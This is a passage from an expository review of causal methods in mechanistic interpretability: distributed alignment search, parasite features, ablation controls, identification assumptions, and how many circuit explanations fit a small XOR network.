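The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. If a researcher stretches it to length 1 before patching, the output is 5. Stretching the connected part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 to length 1 also gives 5, because both connected parts lie along (0, 2, 1). The test fails to single out the third neuron with either calculation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, where rotating the axes can swap the directions' roles. The test is more informative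 in GPT-2, where the connected part of the MLP block's activations can have hundreds of dimensions.

The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues note that the MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers and consider this a failure to find anything. A large percentage reduction in the logit difference can reflect a tiny change in behaviour. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the logit difference halves but the preferred answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal. Three components that each supplied about half of the shift needed would reliably change the answer, even if none could do so alone.

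This choice of measure affects another of Wu and colleagues' findings. They trained DAS on the heads of layer 8 to transfer the order of the names. Each head alone scored 0 per cent, heads 8.6 and 8.10 together scored less than 20 per cent, and the combined output of the attention heads scored about 48 per cent. They conclude that the heads carry the information jointly. The zero scores show that no single head was enough to change the answer, but a head could still have supplied a large share of the signal. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' noising effect of 1.21 for head 8.6 suggests that this head did.

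Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiment on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction could produce one particular answer without representing anything general. Testing each direction on facts not used to train it would show whether this had happened.

The comparison with the whole MLP block favours Makelov and colleagues on the central question. If the block normally carried the order of the names, replacing all its activations should have transferred that order. Two paths within the block could in principle carry the order and cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues find this explanation implausible because they expect similar directions in every MLP block between two communicating components, and all these blocks would have to contain such cancelling pairs. The direction does show how later components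 of GPT-2 would respond to a signal that the block does not usually send.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS normally rotates the activations, which assumes that the network represents each variable along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues dropped this assumption by allowing any reversible map from activations to new coordinates, including curved ones. They proved that some such map makes almost any network match almost any algorithm for its task.

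The theorem requires five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
- Some hidden state in each layer can produce any given output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can identify which input produced each hidden state, compute the algorithm's output for that input, and return a hidden state that makes the network produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

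Such maps can be trained in practice. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and an algorithm that completes IOI sentences by first determining the order of the names. Curved maps achieved nearly perfect scores even on untrained models with random weights. They also fitted the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. For the task with two pairs of items, the most flexible map scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network.

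If every algorithm fits every network, elimination cannot work, because no candidate fails and a good fit for one does not rule out the others.

Two of Sutter and colleagues' results suggest how to restore the test. In the largest Pythia model, straight maps reached a high score only as the model learned the task. Curved maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training, which suggests that they had memorised the names. Requiring a map to work on new kinds of input would therefore exclude some false matches. However, straight maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues caution that they cannot give a formal reason for preferring them.

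It is uncertain whether considering only straight directions loses much. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers had found curved representations in small trained networks, but no example of a pretrained large language model using one as a causal variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

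### False paths through straight directions

Restricting DAS to straight directions does not completely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The neuron encodes whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but no later component uses its output, so the model behaves exactly as before.

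Suppose this neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and another direction is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. "The man" is then (−3, −1) and "the woman" is (3, −1). Patching from "the woman" into "the man" along (1, 1)/√2 adds (3, 3), which gives (0, 2). The second number is now positive, so the model chooses "are" for a single man. Under DAS, this could count as evidence that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

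Removing the same direction also creates a false connection between gender and the choice of verb. "The man" becomes (−1, 1) and gets a plural verb, while "the woman" becomes (2, −2) and keeps a singular one.

The model uses the second direction in this example all the time, unlike the dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues described, so a check for unusual or idle activations might miss the error. Sutter and colleagues call the combination of the two directions a parasite feature. They report finding such features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A researcher can look for this error by checking whether the direction that distinguishes the inputs is connected to the direction that changes the output when the model runs normally.

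Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer another check, comparing the effect of a learned direction with that of the whole activation it comes from. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, even the direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole stream, 140.7 against 123.6 per cent. This is possible because the rest of the stream can push the output the other way.

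For instance, suppose that an activation changes by (1, 1) between two inputs, and that the output is three times the first number minus the second. Patching both numbers raises the output by 2. Patching only the first raises it by 3, because this leaves out the second number's effect of −1. Patching the single direction with the largest effect raises it by about 3.2. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole when the response is approximately linear. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has the opposite effect.

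DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. On the benchmark CausalGym, its median score was two to three times that of patching the whole activation. On film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the effect just before the output of six small models was 2.0 to 4.8 times that of changing the entire input. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to reproduce the effect of changing the input, so the objective had caused most of it.

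A larger effect from patching a learned direction than from patching the whole layer is therefore not better evidence that the network uses the direction. Comparing the two effects would have raised doubts about the MLP direction in GPT-2, where patching the direction gave 46.7 per cent and patching the whole MLP layer gave −8 per cent. But the comparison does not detect every false path. In the network with three neurons, patching the whole hidden layer gives 5, the same as patching the dormant path.

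### Making parts that come out one at a time

Researchers can train a network whose parts are easier to separate, instead of searching for directions in an ordinary one. OpenAI did this in November 2025 with the weight-sparse transformers mentioned earlier. Since most of their weights are zero, each neuron has only a few connections and cannot easily take part in many different calculations. This makes single neurons better candidates for ablation. But this approach, like retraining with dropout, produces a new network, which may solve a task differently from the one already in use. A network with few connections also needs more neurons to do the same amount of computation.

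Parameter decomposition, which researchers have developed since 2025, divides the weights of a network that has already finished training. It writes them as a sum of simpler parts, each of which ideally performs one calculation. In the example with two features, suppose that a weight matrix writes the vector *a*₁ when it reads the first feature and *a*₂ when it reads the second. The matrix is then

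$$W=a_1v_1^{\top}+a_2v_2^{\top}.$$

Deleting the first term stops the first calculation and leaves the second intact, although both read the same two neurons. Deleting a term also interferes less with overlapping features than removing a direction does. If the matrix has one term for each of the three features at 120 degrees, and only the second feature is on, deleting the first term leaves the second term's output at full strength, whereas removing the direction *u*₁ from the activation reduced the second feature's output to 0.75.

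A matrix can be written as a sum of terms in infinitely many ways, just as 5 is both 2 + 3 and 1 + 4. The methods therefore look for a set of terms in which each input needs only a few, so that switching off the others leaves the output unchanged. This assumes that a network's calculations are separate enough for most to be unused on any given input. If removing the unneeded parts has no effect on the inputs used for the search, that is partly because the search selected parts with this property. A researcher has to repeat the ablation on new inputs to learn whether the network itself divides in the same way.

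## What has to be assumed before an effect shows a cause

Whether a researcher removes a head, a neuron or a direction, the step from a measured effect to a causal claim usually takes the same form. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes an example from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The language model Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about the film *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons associated with the film, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. Written out as an argument, the usual inference from such a result is:

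1. The intervention changed only these neurons.
2. The behaviour changed.
3. Removing matched neurons did not change it.
4. Therefore these neurons produce the behaviour.

The fourth statement can be false even if the first three are true, for instance if the neurons supply a constant signal that the model needs for any answer. The argument depends on several unstated identification assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for a measured effect to establish the causal claim drawn from it.

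### What would defeat each step

| Step | What would defeat it | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen component changed | The code alters something else, or the replacement value inserts false information | Check that the residual stream changed by exactly the old activation minus the new one; compare several replacement values |
| The behaviour changed | Only the chosen measure changed, or the examples share a label but not a mechanism | Use a second measure and new examples; report groups of examples separately |
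| Matched removals did not change it | The control removals disturbed the network too little | Match the controls in layer, activation and size of the change |
| So the component produces the behaviour | It supplies something that any answer needs, or other parts can do the same work | Insert its activations from other inputs; remove parts together; predict the results of new interventions |

Code can change the wrong part of a network without raising an error, as Huang found with attention heads. Checking how the residual stream changed would have revealed the mistake immediately.

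It can be hard to tell whether "the behaviour" is a single effect. If removing a head lowers the logit difference by 3 on a fifth of the sentences and by 0 on the rest, the average effect of 0.6 describes neither group. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* therefore sorts examples by how the model seems to process them and looks for a separate circuit for each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses and tests them by checking whether each group's circuit works equally well on the other groups' examples. Even replacing examples with others that have the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit, according to *Certified Circuits* (2026).

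Random controls show only that not every removal does damage. If most neurons are nearly inactive on an input, setting 12 random ones to zero hardly changes the network, while setting 12 very active ones to zero changes it a lot. In one experiment, Yavuz therefore added a second control group of highly active neurons that he did not expect to affect the answer.

### Four conclusions of rising strength

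That experiment also shows that an ablation can pass the usual checks and still leave much unresolved. Yavuz gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. He measured the logit of the right option's letter minus that of the wrong one. He selected 12 neurons because setting them to zero had large effects. Zeroing all 12 lowered this difference by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. On ten new questions, zeroing the same selected neurons lowered it by 24 per cent.

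He then replaced the activations of the 12 neurons with their values from other capital questions, and the measure changed by at most about 1 per cent. The activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical difference of only 0.12 from each neuron's average. Zeroing the neurons had removed a constant signal that the model needed to answer, and Yavuz found no evidence that it removed any information about a particular capital.

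Researchers can draw four conclusions of different strength from an ablation.

| Conclusion | What it requires | Result for Yavuz's 12 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is real | It recurs on new examples, and matched removals do not produce it | Supported |
| The effect is specific | The removal harms this behaviour more than others | Not supported for any one capital, since the same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions |
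| The part contributes in the intact network | Its normal output makes a difference while the other parts work normally | Supported for a constant signal, but not for information about the question |
| The part performs a stated computation | Changing its input or output in new ways has the results that this computation predicts | Not supported for choosing the capital, since activations from other questions leave the answer unchanged |

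Intervening on a part can have a real effect even if that part contributes nothing in the intact network, as with the dormant path that Makelov and colleagues described. The four conclusions do not strictly imply one another, because a part that every behaviour needs contributes to each behaviour without being specific to any.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a part's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, meaning what it does. The causal role is harder to establish. One of their examples comes from research on zebra finches. Briefly silencing a brain region disrupts the birds' song at once, but they recover the song after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate loss came partly from the sudden disturbance to other regions that receive signals from this one.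 Removing part of a network resembles the brief silencing, because the network has no chance to relearn.

To find a part's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation it supposedly performs and working out what should and should not change after an intervention. They use an experiment on mice to show how this can separate rival explanations. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity alone, the two might back each other up, or each might need the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. The result suggests that either half can maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which silencing only one half could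 not have shown.

### The case for exact interventions

Philosophers who defend these methods usually rely on James Woodward's interventionism, which explains causation in terms of what would change if someone manipulated part of a system. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives his definition of a direct cause: X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables stay fixed. A falling barometer, for example, predicts a storm but does not cause it, because moving the needle by hand would not change the weather.

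Woodward also requires that the intervention affect Y only through X. Tian's removal of blocks from a convolutional network fails this condition if X is the width of the window, because it also removed part of the normalisation.

Neural networks meet Woodward's requirements better than almost anything else scientists study. A researcher can set one activation to an exact value, hold every other component at its recorded value, and run the same input again. Ordinary ablation lets later components respond, so a researcher testing whether a head is a direct cause has to hold those components' outputs fixed too. Millière and Buckner argue that researchers can control networks to a degree that neuroscientists cannot currently hope to match with brains.

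Some researchers regard intervention as the remedy for the main weakness of probes, which is that a probe can recover information from a network's activations even if the network does not represent it. If someone throws block letters into a pond, an observer with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond represents the word. Evidence of representation requires more than recoverable information. The activations must also influence the behaviour in a way that makes sense for the task, and the model must be able to represent the feature wrongly.

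Millière and Buckner accept that plain ablation is a limited tool when information is spread over many units. They prefer interventions that edit a representation and produce a result that a hypothesis predicted. One method, iterative nullspace projection, removes a property such as grammatical number from a model's activations:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
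2. Remove the direction that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until probes can no longer predict the property, then measure how well the model performs.

Removing only the first direction might leave the same information available along others. In a related experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) studied how BERT makes a verb agree with its subject when a relative clause separates them. When they changed the activations at the verb to indicate wrongly that it was inside the clause, the model made more errors. The opposite change reduced the errors. General damage to the model could explain the increase in errors but not easily the reduction.

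Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) give another example, from a model trained on descriptions of experiments with coloured liquids. They combined the model's internal representations of two texts, each about someone emptying a different beaker. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but the model's continuations were then consistent with both being empty more often than before, though not always. The same intervention failed in a similar network with random weights. Millière and Buckner caution that the experiments covered only simple situations.

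These experiments are better evidence of a part's role than removal alone, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce the particular change the researchers predicted. But researchers must choose the variables before they can apply Woodward's definition, and the definition does not guarantee that only one description of a network fits the results.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

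In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, so it was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. An explanation had to state which logic gates the network uses and where their values appear in it.

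Their first search began with circuits. They ran every possible part of the network with everything else removed, and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. For each circuit, they listed the ways of interpreting its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the recorded activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose, for example, that a network's last hidden layer has two neurons and that the output is half of their sum minus one half.

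| Inputs A and B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If activations above 0.5 count as "true", neuron 1 computes "A or B", neuron 2 computes "not both", and the output is true when both neurons are. If only activations above 1.5 count as "true", neuron 1 computes "A but not B", neuron 2 computes "B but not A", and the output is true when either neuron is. Both interpretations match every row, but they describe different algorithms.

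The second search began with an algorithm and looked for neurons that behaved like its variables under interchange interventions, which copy activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another. Méloux and colleagues tried only two of the 56 XOR algorithms they had listed. Both fitted the network perfectly, and together they did so in 159 ways.

As the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 in the other search. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent did in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid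 circuits in its last few layers alone.

The first count overstates the disagreement because it includes any circuit that works by itself. In the OR network described earlier, head A alone, head B alone and both heads together would count as three circuits. These are compatible, since all three follow from the fact that either head is enough. The two interpretations of the XOR network differ more seriously. The second search tested candidates with interventions, and many candidates still remained.

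The same problem occurs in language models. Yavuz studied questions that need two steps, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. In three models with one to two billion parameters, he copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into a run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer ("Simba") above the final one. He tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 and found that in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the ranking.

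Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. He judged the separate subsets by their logits and did not check the text the model would generate. Some of the effect also came from general disruption, since copying activations from an unrelated question lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 85 to 92 per cent, depending on the model.

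### Tests on random networks

In 2009 researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Parts of its brain seemed to respond, because the standard analysis they used made many comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, since many methods in the field produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

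They propose a test that applies the same method to a trained network and to *B* copies with random weights. If the explanation of the trained network scores *T*, and the explanation of random copy *b* scores *T*ᵦ, the estimated probability of doing at least as well by chance is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of copies with }T_b\ge T}{B+1}.$$

They used 20 random copies, so the smallest possible value was 1/21, or about 0.048.

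Probes trained on BERT's activations predicted whether a film review was positive better than chance at every layer, but never significantly better than probes trained on random copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed this test only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, probes that predicted the location of places passed it in the final layers.

These experiments tested probes. Comparison with a network that has random weights is a less demanding test for an ablation, because such a network usually cannot do the task and so has no behaviour to lose. Méloux and Dirupo's team call the test a very low bar even for other methods. It is most useful when a search is flexible enough to succeed on almost any network, as the curved maps of Sutter and colleagues did.

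The same paper distinguishes how large an ablation's effect is from where the mechanism is located. Once a researcher has specified the model, the inputs and the intervention, the effect has a single size. That size does not show that the mechanism is located in the ablated component, because other components may also be sufficient for the behaviour.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the three levels of Pearl's causal ladder. Evidence from one level does not by itself justify a claim at a higher level. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes fails to refuse a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its training.

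| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations accompany refusals? | These activations predict refusal | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
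| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular jailbreak? | The change would have worked on this run | The change would work on other prompts |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could interpret about half the claims as stronger than the evidence allowed. They assigned each claim a level of strength based on its verbs, such as "encodes" and "mediates". Researchers may use these words loosely, so the study shows that readers might misunderstand the claims, but it doesn't measure how many are false.

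Joshi and colleagues treat the claim that a component was necessary on a particular input as a counterfactual, which they consider very hard to verify in practice. Part of this difficulty disappears with a network, because a researcher can run the same sentence with and without a head. But the researcher must still decide what to hold fixed, a difficulty Joshi and colleagues also identify. For example, the damage from removing the Name Movers depends on whether the backup heads can respond, so an experiment that lets them respond measures a different effect from one that holds them fixed.

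### Proposals to state the assumptions

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) list the assumptions behind activation patching: the proposed circuit includes every causal path, patching does not activate paths that are normally idle, and the measure captures the behaviour in question. They argue that a high faithfulness score does not show that these assumptions hold.

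Lin and Liu looked in ten papers, covering four kinds of method, for the assumptions needed to infer a cause from an effect. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. Lin and Liu also report no dedicated sections in another 30 papers.

The audit gives only weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person classified them. The people who classified the other 30 worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract would not normally show whether a paper contains such a section, so the result of zero is little evidence about the full texts. Two coders agreed in only 57 per cent of cases on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted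 a score for an assumption, depending on how they settled disagreements.

A paper can also test an assumption without listing it. For example, Wang and colleagues' completeness test checked whether their IOI circuit left out other paths, but Lin and Liu classified the paper as having no test that could have counted against its assumptions.

Their argument for disclosure does not depend on these counts. They ask the authors of a causal claim to do five things:

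- State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
- Name the strategy that is meant to establish it.
- List the assumptions, with the reasons for believing each one.
- Test each main assumption, measure how much the conclusion depends on it, or state what result would count against it.
- Explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

To the objection that such sections would become a formality, Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should distinguish real tests from routine wording. The most useful of the five requirements seems to be naming a result that would count against an assumption. In Yavuz's first experiment, someone who assumed that the 12 neurons carried information about the capital would have had to name such a result in advance. An obvious choice is that activations from other questions would leave the answer unchanged, and Yavuz found that they did.

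### Whether several explanations can be correct

Some researchers and philosophers deny that a behaviour needs a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view in their study of XOR networks and draw a comparison with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the same motions using different basic quantities but make identical predictions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports different circuits for the same computation in Pythia models and compares them to degeneracy in biology, where parts with different structures perform the same function.

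Experiments can test whether different circuits do the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different but defensible choices of analysis and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Claims about different circuits are also easier to reconcile when they are modest. For example, heads A and B can each be sufficient, but they cannot each be the only head that matters.

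A related proposal is to judge explanations by how well they predict the results of interventions, including new ones. In the salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation *e* as a simplified model of the network that answers questions about it. If *q* is a question, such as what happens when a certain head is removed, the explanation's error is

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{the network's answer to }q,\ e\text{'s answer to }q)\big],$$

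where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are, and the average covers all the questions that matter for the purpose. Two explanations with the same error on these questions are equally good for that purpose, even if they describe different algorithms.

Both interpretations of the invented XOR network match it on all four normal inputs, but a new intervention gives a result that neither predicts. Suppose we run the network on the inputs 0 and 1, where neuron 2 has an activation of 2, and replace neuron 1's activation with the one it has on the inputs 0 and 0, which is 0. On the first interpretation, "A or B" is now false, so the output should be 0. On the second, "B but not A" is still true, so the output should be 1. The network's actual output is 0.5.

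Prediction is therefore a better test than agreement with the original data, but its value depends on the choice of interventions. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a chosen set of tests is informative only if those tests rule out explanations that would fail elsewhere. For instance, probes built on the features of sparse autoencoders have failed on inputs that differed from their training data. One intervention on which two explanations disagree, like the one above, is more useful than many on which they agree.

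More than one explanation can pass this test. In the XOR network, 159 passed, each correctly predicting the results of interventions on its own variables. They can all be true as descriptions of what happens when someone changes those neurons. They conflict only if each is also taken to be the algorithm the network uses, and passing the test does not establish that.
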